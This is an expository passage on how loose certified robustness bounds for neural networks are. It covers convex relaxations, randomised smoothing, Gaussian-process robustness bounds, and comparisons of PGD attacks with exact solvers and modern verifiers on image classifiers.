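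These theorems all rule out a fast method that guarantees a small error in advance for every network. They concern the hardest networks of a given kind, and Soltanalian states explicitly that the result does not show typical trained networks to be hard. A fast verifier could still be nearly exact on every network anyone has trained. It could also compute a bound on its error after each run that is usually small but occasionally enormous.

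### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues studied one family of methods, layer-wise convex relaxations, which includes the triangle relaxation and most methods that propagate straight-line bounds. Some of these methods are *primal*, meaning they replace each ReLU with a larger region and find the highest output that the regions allow. Others are *dual*, meaning they let connected quantities differ but add a penalty for each difference.

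The dual view can keep the exact ReLU, so it looks as if it ought to give tighter bounds. In the running example, let the inputs to the two neurons be free numbers p and q instead of x and x − 0.5, and charge prices of 0.5 and −0.5 for the differences:

ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(q) + 0.5(x − p) − 0.5(x − 0.5 − q).

If p = x and q = x − 0.5, both charges are zero and the expression equals f(x). Its maximum over all permitted x, p and q is therefore a safe bound. The x terms cancel, leaving

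0.25 + [ReLU(p) − 0.5p] + [0.5q − 2·ReLU(q)].

The first bracket is at most 0.5 for p between −1 and 1, and the second is at most 0 for q between −1.5 and 0.5. The bound is 0.75, the same as the triangle relaxation gave, although this calculation uses no triangle. Other multipliers also give safe bounds, but none gives a lower one.

Salman and colleagues prove that this agreement holds more generally. Given the same pre-activation bounds, three quantities are equal: the best layer-wise primal bound, the best bound from its dual, and the best bound from the dual of the original problem with exact activation functions. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid and several other common activation functions. Faster methods in the family, such as CROWN, DeepPoly and Fast-Lin, can at best match this value. Better dual variables or a better optimiser therefore cannot bring the bound in the running example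 below 0.75.

The barrier applies to only one family of methods. It doesn't cover semidefinite relaxations, which track products of pairs of quantities, or methods that constrain several neurons jointly, split the problem into cases or bound a Lipschitz constant. The theorem also doesn't quantify the gap between the barrier and the worst-case value, so Salman and colleagues had to investigate it by experiment.

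### Points that the network never reaches

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that joint constraints don't get past the barrier in general, although a joint constraint on both neurons made the bound for the running example exact. The result covers the strongest possible layer-wise method, which handles all the neurons in a layer together. For each layer, this method uses the *convex hull* of the possible values, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

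Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). The point (1, 1) lies halfway between these two, so the convex hull contains it. But no input produces it, because whenever u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.

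The rest of the network uses four more ReLUs to compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. Low outputs are the bad ones here. The true minimum is 1, but the formula gives 0 at the unreachable point (1, 1). A layer-wise method cannot rule out that point later, because its constraints on later layers only connect neighbouring layers. Its guaranteed minimum is therefore 0 or lower, an error of at least 1. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error at least 1,000. Mao and colleagues prove that for any input set with flat sides and any size of error, some network produces an error that large.

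This failure occurs only with a second nonlinear layer. If the output is just a weighted sum of the first layer's neurons, as in the running example, taking the convex hull adds no error, because a weighted sum always reaches its maximum over the hull at a point that the network can produce. But this strongest relaxation can be hard to compute. Soltanalian's hard networks also have a single hidden layer, so a fast way to compute it would also solve those puzzles quickly.

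Constraints that span several layers can remove the point (1, 1), but the large error can return in a deeper network. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass values along unchanged between the two halves of the network. With enough of these layers, even a method that analyses 99% of the layers together never covers both halves at once, and its error can again be arbitrarily large. Unlike the hardness results, this result does not depend on any assumption about P and NP, and it holds even with unlimited computing time. The proofs have passed the proof checker Lean.

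The size of the error also depends on how a network expresses a function. Mao and colleagues write the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives this an upper bound of 1.5, while a constraint linking the neuron to both inputs gives the exact value, 1. They also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version that the strongest layer-wise method bounds exactly. But their proof builds this version by adding neurons that clip the output to its true range, so building it requires already knowing that range.

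### An error bound that does exist

A priori error bounds that grow with the network's weights are still possible. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves one for the triangle relaxation of a network with one hidden layer. Let ε be at least the distance between the input where the relaxed problem reaches its maximum and the input where the real network reaches its maximum.

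Each neuron then adds one term to the error bound. Suppose the neuron has output weight c, pre-activation bounds l and u, and an input that changes by at most w when x moves by 1. Its term is

- c × u/(u − l) × (min(εw, u) − l) if c is positive;
- |c| × min(εw, u) if c is negative.

In the running example, w = 1 for both neurons. The table uses ε = 0 for someone who knows the two maxima occur at the same input, and ε = 2 for someone who knows only that every x lies between −1 and 1.

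| Neuron | c | l and u | Term if ε = 0 | Term if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | −2 | −1.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Error bound | | | 0.5 | 2 |

The true error is 0.25, so both error bounds are correct but loose. With ε = 0, the formula uses the tallest gap between the triangle and the ReLU for neuron a, which is 0.5 and occurs where the neuron's input is zero. But f reaches its maximum where that input is 0.5, and the gap there is only 0.25.

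The two maxima coincide in the running example, at x = 0.5, but for a real network nobody could confirm this without finding the true maximum. Anderson and colleagues expect ε to be close to zero in practice, because they think a worst-case input for the network is likely to be one for the relaxation too, and they use the ε = 0 version for the rest of their analysis. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose, which is choosing where to split the input set. (They prove that choosing the split that most reduces the actual error is NP-hard.) However, the bound is guaranteed only with a proven ε.

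The guaranteed version can be too large to be useful. In the running example, running the network once on the witness x = 0 gives an output of 0, so the bound of 0.75 is at most 0.75 too high, whereas the theorem's error bound is 2. On Soltanalian's networks, taking ε from the size of the input set gives an error bound of 5m/3, although the output never exceeds m/3. Even the optimistic version gives m/2. A quickly computed error bound doesn't contradict the hardness results, because on the hard networks it is too large to separate the two cases.

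### The best bound for the available information

Papers sometimes call a bound optimal or tight when no better bound follows from the facts the method uses. Such a bound can still be loose. In the running example, interval arithmetic is optimal in this sense because no bound lower than 1 follows from the separate ranges of a and b, but 1 is twice the worst-case value.

Suppose a function f is known only to satisfy f(0) = 0 and to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The tightest guaranteed upper bound on f(x) for x between −1 and 1 is then 1, because |x| meets both conditions and reaches 1. The bound is furthest off for the function with the lowest maximum that meets the same conditions. That maximum is 0, because f(0) = 0 rules out anything lower and the function that is 0 everywhere meets both conditions. The bound is therefore at most 1 too high for any function that meets them.

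Adding the observations at −1 and 1 makes the bound exact for the running example, but the lowest possible worst-case value is still 0. The function that is 0 everywhere fits the same facts, and for that function the bound is 0.5 too high. No calculation can tell the two functions apart without another observation.

If every permitted input lies within a distance r of an observed one, we know in advance that the best bound is loose by at most r times the Lipschitz constant. With one input variable between −1 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, a hundred evenly spaced observations guarantee an error of at most 0.01. The number of observations needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables. For images of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, putting every possible image within 0.25 of an observed one in each pixel takes at least 2⁷⁸⁴ observations, or about 10²³⁶.

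*Randomised smoothing* is the best-known case of a certificate that is optimal in this way. It turns a classifier into a new, smoothed one, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can then move without changing that answer. With two classes, noise of standard deviation σ, and a probability p above one half for the most common class, the safe radius in Euclidean distance is at least

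σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. In practice p comes from sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability instead of with certainty. Salman and colleagues place the method outside their framework, and the barrier does not apply to it.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no formula using only p and σ can guarantee a larger radius, because for some classifier with the same p, the smoothed answer changes just beyond this one. How close the certified radius is to the true one depends on the classifier. For example, at the input x = 0, σ = 1 and p = 0.9 certify a radius of 1.28. If the classifier returns class A for every number below 1.28 and class B above it, its smoothed version changes its answer at exactly x = 1.28, so the certified radius is exact.

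A second classifier returns class B only between −0.126 and 0.126, and class A everywhere else. When x = 0, the noisy input lands in that strip 10% of the time, so p is again 0.9 and the certified radius is again 1.28. But moving x away from 0 makes the noisy input less likely to land in the strip, so the smoothed classifier returns A for every input and its true safe radius is infinite. More samples at x = 0 with the same noise would give a more precise estimate of p but would never distinguish the two classifiers. Noise one-tenth as strong would distinguish them quickly, because the probability of class A at x = 0 would be almost 1 for the first classifier and about 0.21 for the second.

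## How variance and Lipschitz constants affect the bound: Gaussian processes

A trained network is one fixed function, so its worst-case value is a single number. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over the functions that could have produced the available data. Its worst-case behaviour is therefore expressed as a probability, and a safe bound is a number that this probability provably never exceeds.

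A Gaussian process gives the output at each input a normal distribution, and a formula called the *kernel* sets the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. The distribution before any data is the *prior*. Conditioning on data gives the *posterior*, which is another Gaussian process. The posterior mean is the prediction, and the posterior variance measures the remaining uncertainty, which is usually small near the data and large far from it. A fully connected network with random weights behaves more and more like a Gaussian process as its layers get wider, so Gaussian processes are also useful for understanding networks.

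### How likely is a large change nearby?

In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) study the probability that some input near a test point gives an output more than δ lower than the test point's. For a test point x\*, a set T of inputs around it and a function z drawn from the posterior, this is the probability φ that z(x\*) − z(x) exceeds δ for at least one x in T. Only falls in the output count, because a rise in the correct class's score does no harm.

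Checking each input separately does not give the probability that all inputs in T are safe. If ten inputs have independent outputs and each is safe with probability 0.85, all ten are safe with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't work for a Gaussian process, because neighbouring outputs are far from independent and T contains infinitely many inputs.

At any single input, the change is a normal variable with a known mean and variance, so the probability that it exceeds δ is easy to compute. The largest change over T is not normal, and its distribution depends on how the outputs across T vary together. Exact formulas for that distribution exist for only a very limited class of Gaussian processes, so Cardelli and colleagues derive an upper bound.

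### Deriving the bound

The change at each input has a predictable part, which is the difference between the posterior means at x\* and x, and a random part with mean zero. The largest total change is at most the largest mean change plus the largest random change. This step already makes the bound somewhat loose if the two maxima occur at different inputs.

The *Borell-TIS inequality* limits how far the largest random change can rise above its expected value, E. For any positive u,

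P(largest random change > E + u) ≤ exp(−u²/2ξ),

where ξ is the highest variance of the change at any single input in T. The inequality doesn't say what E is, so the proof needs another tool for that.

*Dudley's entropy integral* bounds E by measuring how many meaningfully different inputs T contains. It defines the distance d between two inputs as the standard deviation of the difference between their outputs. Inputs a tiny distance apart have almost the same output in every likely function, so they hardly count as separate. If N(z) is the number of balls of radius z needed to cover T, and R is the largest distance between two inputs in T, then

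E ≤ 12 ∫ √(ln N(z)) dz, with z running from 0 to R/2.

Suppose T is a cube with m dimensions and sides of length D, and d is never more than K times the ordinary distance. Cardelli and colleagues then use N(z) ≤ (√m × K × D/z + 1)ᵐ. Putting this into the integral gives the *entropy term*. Their Theorem 1 subtracts both losses from δ:

η = δ − largest mean change − entropy term.

If η is positive, φ is at most exp(−η²/2ξ). If η is zero or negative, the theorem gives no bound, and we know only that φ is at most 1 because it is a probability.

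The formula is safe only if every constant in it is at least as large as its true value, so the computation over-approximates again.

| Constant | Meaning | How the computation gets a safe value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest mean change | Greatest fall in the posterior mean within T | Straight-line bounds on the kernel, refined by splitting T |
| ξ | Highest variance of the change from x\* | A convex relaxation |
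| K | Local Lipschitz constant of the distance d | From the prior alone, ignoring the data |
| R | Largest distance d between two inputs in T | Twice the largest distance from x\* |
| m and D | Dimension and side length of T | Known exactly |

(Splitting T, a form of branch and bound, can pin down the highest posterior mean, but that is a different question from how likely a sampled function is to change by δ.)

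The safe value for R should be 2√ξ, because ξ is a variance and d is a standard deviation. The paper's appendix prints it as 2ξ, which is smaller whenever ξ is below 1. On a small enough input set, a program using the printed formula could return an entropy term below the true E, so its result would not be guaranteed.

### An example with a known answer

Random linear functions are simple enough to solve exactly. Let z(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are independent standard normal variables, and let T be a square with sides of 0.2 centred on x\*. The mean change is zero everywhere. The distance d is the Euclidean distance, so K = 1. The corners are farthest from the centre, which gives ξ = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and R is the square's diagonal, about 0.283.

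A linear function always changes most at a corner, so the largest change is 0.1 × (|w₁| + |w₂|). The expected size of each weight is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the true E is about 0.16. The change exceeds 0.5 when |w₁| + |w₂| is greater than 5. The probability of this is

1 − (2Φ(5/√2) − 1)² ≈ 0.0008,

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The true answer at δ = 0.5 is therefore about 0.08%.

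The entropy term is

12 ∫ √(2 ln(0.283/z + 1)) dz ≈ 3.25, with z running from 0 to 0.141.

This is about 20 times the true E and makes η = 0.5 − 3.25 = −2.75, so the theorem gives no bound, even though the event almost never happens. For the theorem to guarantee a probability of at most 1%, δ must be about 3.68. The true probability of a change that large is about 10⁻¹⁴⁸.

Most of this loss comes from Dudley's integral. With the exact E of 0.16, the Borell-TIS inequality gives a bound of exp(−0.34²/0.04), or about 5.5%, which is nearly 70 times too high but still a useful guarantee. Without the factor of 12, the integral would be 0.27, less than twice the true E. But without that factor, the proof of Dudley's inequality would not cover every Gaussian process.

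The way the proof counts balls also loosens the bound, though by less. It counts how many balls of a given diameter cover the cube, but sets that diameter equal to the permitted radius, so the balls are half as wide as they could be. Correcting this lowers the entropy term from 3.25 to about 2.74.

### What variance and K do to the bound

For random linear functions on a centred cube, the entropy term is about 8.1 × m × K × D and the true E is about 0.4 × m × K × D. The entropy term is always about 20 times E, but the difference between them is about 7.7 × m × K × D, so it grows in proportion to K, the side length and the number of inputs. This growing difference is the clearest sense in which a larger Lipschitz constant makes the bound looser.

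K and the variance rise together in this example because scaling up the weights increases both. In a trained Gaussian process they may not rise together, since K comes from the prior while ξ and R depend on the posterior. Changing one quantity at a time in the example shows that R affects the bound more.

| Values used in the example | Entropy term |
|---|---|
| K = 1, R = 0.283 | 3.25 |
| K doubled, R unchanged | 3.74 |
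| R doubled, K unchanged | 5.47 |
| R divided by ten, K unchanged | 0.48 |

K appears only inside a logarithm, whereas R sets the range of the integral. Data that reduce the posterior variance can therefore shrink the entropy term a lot, even though the computed K does not depend on those data. Reducing K by a factor of ten as well would lower the last figure only from 0.48 to 0.32.

The effect on the final probability is less regular. In the next table, δ stays at 0.5 and every random function is multiplied by K, so each weight has standard deviation K.

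| K | True probability | Safe bound | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.15 | practically 0 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.0008 | 1 (no bound from the theorem) | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1 (no bound from the theorem) | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1 (no bound from the theorem) | 0.08 |

The looseness rises from almost nothing to almost 1 and then falls. With very high variance, a large change is likely, so even the trivial bound of 1 is close to the true value. A larger bound therefore isn't necessarily a looser one. Between K = 3 and K = 10, the bound stays at 1 while the looseness falls from 0.58 to 0.08.

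### Sampling functions from a trained process

Cardelli and colleagues compared their bound with samples from a Gaussian process trained on 128 noisy values of a quadratic function with two inputs. They placed a square with sides of 0.2 around each of two test points. Near (0, 0) the posterior mean is almost flat and the variance is low. Near (3, 3) the mean changes quickly and the variance is high.

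They drew 10,000 functions from the posterior and evaluated each one at 2,025 grid points around the test point. The share of functions that changed by more than δ at some grid point is an estimate of φ. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is too low, because some functions may change by more than δ only between grid points. But every input in the square is within about 0.003 of a point on the 45-by-45 grid, so the underestimate should be small for smooth functions. The gap between the bound and the estimate is then mostly due to looseness in the bound.

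For values of δ up to 0.2, the bound was consistently higher at (3, 3) than at (0, 0), as expected from the behaviour of the true probability. The gap also looked larger at (3, 3). Cardelli and colleagues conclude that "higher variance will generally imply a looser bound", and attribute this partly to the over-approximated constants.

The random linear functions support this reasoning, since the excess in the entropy term grows with the standard deviation. But the sentence is qualitative and gives no way to calculate looseness from variance. In the table above, the looseness of the probability can even fall as the variance rises. The experiment also compares only two points, which differ in both variance and the slope of the mean, so it can't separate the two effects.

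The same paper applies the bound to images of handwritten digits, using a Gaussian process trained on 1,000 of them. For three test images, it lets the pixels in a small patch change by up to 0.05 or 0.15 and bounds the probability that confidence in the correct class falls by more than δ. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.15 almost doubled the bound for some of the 14 patches and barely changed it for others. The patches may differ in robustness, or the bound may have become much looser for some of them.

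The grid check could have helped distinguish between these explanations, but Cardelli and colleagues found it infeasible because an accurate estimate needs a fine grid over many dimensions. With 45 values per pixel, as in the two-dimensional test, a patch of only 25 pixels would need 45²⁵ grid points, or about 2 × 10⁴¹.

They also report that the less robust patches had higher posterior variance nearby. This agreement is weak evidence that the bound is accurate. The robustness figures are upper bounds that increase with the variance of the change, so part of the agreement follows from how they are calculated.

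### In what sense the bound is tight

The paper's abstract calls its upper bounds "tight", and its conclusion says that the Borell-TIS inequality and Dudley's integral are known to give tight bounds. This has some basis in the theory of Gaussian processes, where "tight" often refers to how a bound grows or shrinks, ignoring fixed constants.

In the linear case, for very large δ, the true probability falls roughly as exp(−δ²/0.04), while the Borell-TIS bound falls as exp(−(δ − 3.25)²/0.04). As δ grows, the bound's exponent approaches the true one in relative terms, from 46% of it at δ = 10 to 94% at δ = 100. Below δ = 3.25 the inequality gives no bound. A typical change is about 0.16, so the exponent is accurate only for changes far too large to occur in practice.

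Dudley's integral is not always tight, even ignoring fixed constants. *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) points out that the exceptions "cannot be dismissed as exotic" and gives ellipsoids as an example. If the kth axis of an ellipsoid has a length proportional to 1/(√k × ln k), the expected maximum of a random linear function stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows, but Dudley's bound grows without limit. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity* (2015) uses such axes to show that the integral is suboptimal. In m dimensions, the bound can be off by a factor of at most log m, again ignoring fixed constants (*The power of random information for numerical approximation and integration*, 2022). In two dimensions, those constants are the main problem.

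A bound with a better rate can still be numerically looser. Dudley's integral is a form of *chaining*, which approximates each input by points on finer and finer grids and adds up the possible change at each step. Michel Talagrand's *generic chaining* improves on it and gives the right order of magnitude for every Gaussian process, but Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, explain that generic chaining "is not optimized for sharp constants". The standard proof includes a factor of e^4.5, or about 90. They avoid this factor by integrating the failure probabilities numerically and capping each one at 1.

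On the random linear functions, using nested square grids for the chaining, the methods give the following values for E.

| Method | Value for E |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.16 |
| Generic chaining, integrated numerically | 0.61 |
| Entropy term in Cardelli and colleagues | 3.25 |
| Generic chaining, standard constant | about 32 |

The method with the best theoretical guarantee gives either the best or the worst bound, depending on how the constant is calculated. Even 0.61 is too high to be useful at δ = 0.5, because η would still be negative.

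For Theorem 1, "tight" fairly describes the exponent for extremely large changes. The computed probability may still be far from the true one, and the paper measures this gap only at two points in a two-dimensional problem.

### Later bounds for Gaussian processes

Most later work bounds a different quantity, which is the distance between the posterior mean μ(x) and the unknown true function f(x). A *uniform* error bound covers every input in a region at once. In *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) assume that f is itself a sample from the Gaussian process, and prove that with probability at least 1 − p,

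|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β × σ(x) + γ for every x in the region.

Here σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation, and β = 2 ln(G/p), where G is the number of points in an imaginary grid over the region. The small extra term γ covers the inputs between grid points and depends on the grid spacing and on Lipschitz constants, including one for f.

When no Lipschitz constant for f is known, they derive one, which was 10 to 100 times too large in their simulation. They use the same tools as Cardelli and colleagues, an entropy bound followed by the Borell-TIS inequality. The overestimate hardly affects the final bound, because the constant is multiplied by the grid spacing, which can be arbitrarily small. On a 10-by-10 square with p = 0.01 and a spacing of 10⁻⁸, √β is about 9.6. If the Lipschitz constant is 100 times too large, making the grid 100 times finer cancels the error and raises √β only to about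 10.5. In Cardelli and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the entropy term is subtracted directly from δ, so any overestimate of it is subtracted in full.

This kind of bound can also be calculated exactly for random linear functions. With no data, μ(x) is 0 and σ(x) is the distance from the origin. The function stays within c × σ(x) everywhere as long as the combined length of the two weights, √(w₁² + w₂²), is at most c. The probability of this is 99% when c = √(2 ln 100), or about 3.03. The factor of 9.6 is therefore about three times as large as it needs to be, compared with 20 times for the entropy term. This ratio is the same everywhere, but the excess width is proportional to σ(x), so it is largest where the posterior variance is highest.

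More data can also tighten the bound by reducing the variance. In *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023) show that with N observations, the error bound scales with √(ln N) × σ(x) + 1/N, so it can approach zero if the data become dense enough for σ(x) to fall faster than √(ln N) grows. They also warn against using a single accuracy figure for a whole region when the data are unevenly spread, because the part with the fewest observations determines that figure.

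Multiplying everything by σ(x) has a drawback of its own, which Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) address in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*. The posterior standard deviation σ(x) combines uncertainty from a lack of nearby data with uncertainty from noise in the data. It is largest far from any observation, so a bound that scales its allowance for noise by σ(x) makes the largest allowance there, even though noisy measurements have little effect on the estimate at those points.

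Their method treats the two parts separately. They assume f is a fixed function whose complexity, measured by a norm suited to the kernel, is at most B. Suppose B = 5 and the prior standard deviation is 1. Far from the data, f can differ from the estimate by up to 5, and the separated bound is only slightly above 5. A method that instead multiplied σ(x) by the sum of 5 and a noise allowance of 4 would give a bound of 9 there.

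In simulations with one to three inputs and up to 1,000 observations, Teutsch and colleagues compared the total size of the uncertainty region under each method. Their region was always smaller than the one from a widely used bound based on σ(x) alone, and the advantage grew with the number of inputs. A third method did up to 7.5% better when there were few observations, but deteriorated as data accumulated. Teutsch and colleagues say these results demonstrate tightness, but the comparison ranks the bounds without measuring how far the best one lies above the true error.

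In a separate experiment, the researchers chose the function that a simulated controller had to learn, so they could calculate the lowest control cost that was safely achievable. After 1,000 observations, the controller that used their bound came close to that cost. This suggests that the bound's remaining looseness mattered little for that task, which had a single state variable.

Liu and Kok also use real data, where the true function is unknown. They score each method by the average width of its intervals, with a heavy penalty if the intervals contain too few of the test observations. On five of six datasets, their bounds on the highest and lowest unseen values had the best score. A good score means that the intervals are narrow and contain most of the test data, but it doesn't measure how much narrower a guaranteed interval could be, because the test data may not include the worst case.

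## Comparing the bound with the worst input found

The most common way to judge a guaranteed bound is to search automatically for a bad input and report the gap between the bound and the model's behaviour on the worst input found. A large gap is stronger evidence that the bound is loose when the search is good.

### How an attack searches

An *attack* is an automated search for a witness. The standard one is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It starts at a permitted input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the output fastest. If a step leaves the input set, PGD moves back to the nearest permitted input. Qin and colleagues write each step as

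new x = Proj(x + η × gradient at x),

where η sets the step size and Proj is the move back into the input set. If each pixel may change only by a limited amount, Proj just resets any pixel that has gone too far to its limit. For a classifier, the output is usually a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, so a positive value means that the attack has succeeded. (The name says "descent" because many papers minimise the correct class's lead, which is the same search with the sign reversed.)

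In the running example, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 0.75, which is 0.25 too high. The observed gap depends on where the search starts and how far it moves at each step.

| Start | Step | Best output found | Observed gap | Shortfall of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −0.5 | any | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| x = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| x = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The search from x = −0.5 is stuck on the flat part, so the gap is three times the looseness. The second search jumps back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6 without landing on the peak. Smaller steps fix the second search, but they don't help a search that starts on the flat part.

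The usual remedy is to restart the search from random inputs. Half of the input set in the running example is flat, so one random start fails half the time, but 20 starts all fail only about once in a million attempts. Qin and colleagues use 20 restarts for this reason. But if only a millionth of the input set leads to the maximum, 20 starts all miss it 99.998% of the time. Nobody knows what fraction leads to the maximum in a real network, and it is possible to deliberately build networks whose gradients don't lead to their bad inputs.

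### Splitting the gap with an exact solver

Salman and colleagues used PGD to find out whether the convex relaxation barrier matters in practice. They solved about 100 million small optimisation problems on 1,000 machines, which took 22 years of processor time. The networks they tested classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

Salman and colleagues also ran an exact solver on some of the digit networks, so the observed gap can be divided into its two parts. The solver, from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), gives each unstable neuron an on-or-off variable and searches over the combinations. They set a time limit of one hour. If the solver finishes for every image, the robust error is known exactly. Otherwise, the unresolved images leave a range of possible values.

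The table covers three networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. One was trained on ordinary images, one on images altered by PGD, and one by minimising a bound from a relaxation. The figures are percentages of the test images, and the last three rows are calculated from the others.

| | PGD-trained | Ordinary training | Relaxation-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
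| Robust error found by PGD | 15.86 | 53.37 | 13.39 |
| Robust error from the exact solver | 16.25 to 34.37 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 14.45 |
| Limit from the best layer-wise relaxation | 61.59 | 97.95 | 17.24 |
| Observed gap | 45.73 | 44.58 | 3.85 |
| Looseness | 27.22 to 45.34 | 3.91 to 44.58 | 2.79 |
| Shortfall of PGD | 0.39 to 18.51 | 0 to 40.67 | 1.06 |

The first two networks have almost the same observed gap, but very different evidence of looseness. For the PGD-trained network, at least 27 of the 46 points are looseness, so the barrier clearly matters. For the ordinary network, looseness could account for as little as 4 points, in which case PGD would have missed bad inputs for about 40% of the images. The solver ran out of time on too many images to determine how much of this network's gap is looseness. PGD may have missed bad inputs that the solver also failed to find, even though PGD's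 figure and the solver's lower limit are identical for this network.

For the relaxation-trained network, the solver finished on every image, so the gap can be split exactly into its two sources. The gap is small, and about a quarter of it comes from PGD failing to find the worst input. Salman and colleagues trained three more networks in the same way for larger pixel changes, and there PGD's failures accounted for most of the gap.

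| Largest change per pixel | Observed gap | Shortfall of PGD | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.65 | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| 0.3 | 2.88 | 2.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |

The looseness is low partly because few images are robust, and only a robust image that the verifier fails to certify makes the bound too high. At a limit of 0.4, the true robust error is 83.17%, so a verifier that certified nothing would give a bound of 100%, only 16.83 points too high.

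These results also show that PGD regularly misses bad inputs on small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, the exact solver found a higher robust error than PGD for every network compared. In Salman and colleagues' study, the largest difference was on a PGD-trained network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. PGD found bad inputs for 11.51% of the images and the solver found them for at least 14.36%, so PGD missed at least 19.8% of the vulnerable images.

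### The gap in certified radii

Salman and colleagues compared radii on larger networks, but used only ten images for each. They used binary search to find the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded and the largest at which each relaxation still gave a proof. These are the average radii for four of the digit networks, measured as the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Best relaxation | PGD | Ratio |
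|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, ordinary training | 0.019 | 0.053 | 2.8 |
| Small convolutional, PGD-trained | 0.086 | 0.155 | 1.8 |
| Small convolutional, relaxation-trained | 0.161 | 0.227 | 1.4 |
| Nine hidden layers of 500, PGD-trained | 0.029 | 0.129 | 4.5 |

The reported MNIST ratios of 1.5 to 5 apply to ordinary and PGD-trained networks. Training with a relaxation kept the ratios below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the ratios were mostly between about 1.5 and 2.

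This experiment didn't use an exact solver, so we can't tell how much of each ratio comes from looseness in the bound. If the true radius for the last network were 0.03, the relaxation would be nearly exact and PGD would be missing bad inputs at less than a quarter of the distance it reported. The robust-error results make that unlikely, but they come from much smaller networks. Salman and colleagues describe the two experiments together as evidence of an inherent barrier. That evidence comes mainly from the robust-error experiment, because the exact solver used there establishes a minimum amount of looseness.

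### What later verifiers have achieved

Better verifiers have since closed much of the gap, mainly by splitting problems into cases. Three papers tested verifiers on the same two networks, both trained on attacked images, using the same attack results and 200 images per network. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 for the digit network and 2/255 for the photograph network. The table gives robust accuracy, with lower bounds from proofs and upper bounds from attacks.

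| Verifier | Digits: images certified | Photographs: images certified |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 1.0% | 21.5% |
| PRIMA (joint constraints on several neurons) | 44.5% | 38.0% |
| β-CROWN | 70.5% | 46.5% |
| BICCOS, best version for each network | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Clip-and-Verify, best version for each network | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Upper limit from attacks | 76.5% | 65.0% |

The first three rows come from *Beta-CROWN* (2021). The BICCOS results come from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), and the newest results come from *Clip-and-Verify* (2025). This table doesn't show which of the last two verifiers is better, because results depend on the computer and the time limit. On the hardware used for *Clip-and-Verify*, BICCOS certified 76.0% and 51.0%.

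For the digit network, the best proof and the attack now both give 76.5%. The robust accuracy on these 200 images is therefore exactly 76.5%, and the attack had already found a bad input for every image that has one. CROWN certified only 1.0%, so the whole 75.5-point gap between its bound and the attack was looseness. Nobody could have known this when PRIMA's 44.5% was the best certified result, because the attack might have missed bad inputs for the 32% of images that PRIMA had not certified and the attack had not broken.

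The photograph network still has a gap of 10.5 points, or 21 images. At least 33 of the 43.5 points in CROWN's original gap came from looseness in its bound, because BICCOS has certified the images that made up those 33 points. The remaining 21 images could be robust ones that BICCOS can't certify, vulnerable ones that the attack failed to break, or a mixture.

Larger networks tend to leave more requirements neither proved nor refuted, but size alone doesn't determine the gap. In a set of 200 problems from the 2024 verification competition, based on a dataset with 100 classes of photographs, at most 168 requirements could hold, and the best version of *Clip-and-Verify* proved 131. In *Beta-CROWN*'s tests on 1,000 images, 62.0% were certified for a digit network with eight layers of 100 neurons, while the attack set an upper limit of 82.0%. For a residual network that classifies photographs,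 both figures were 24.8%.

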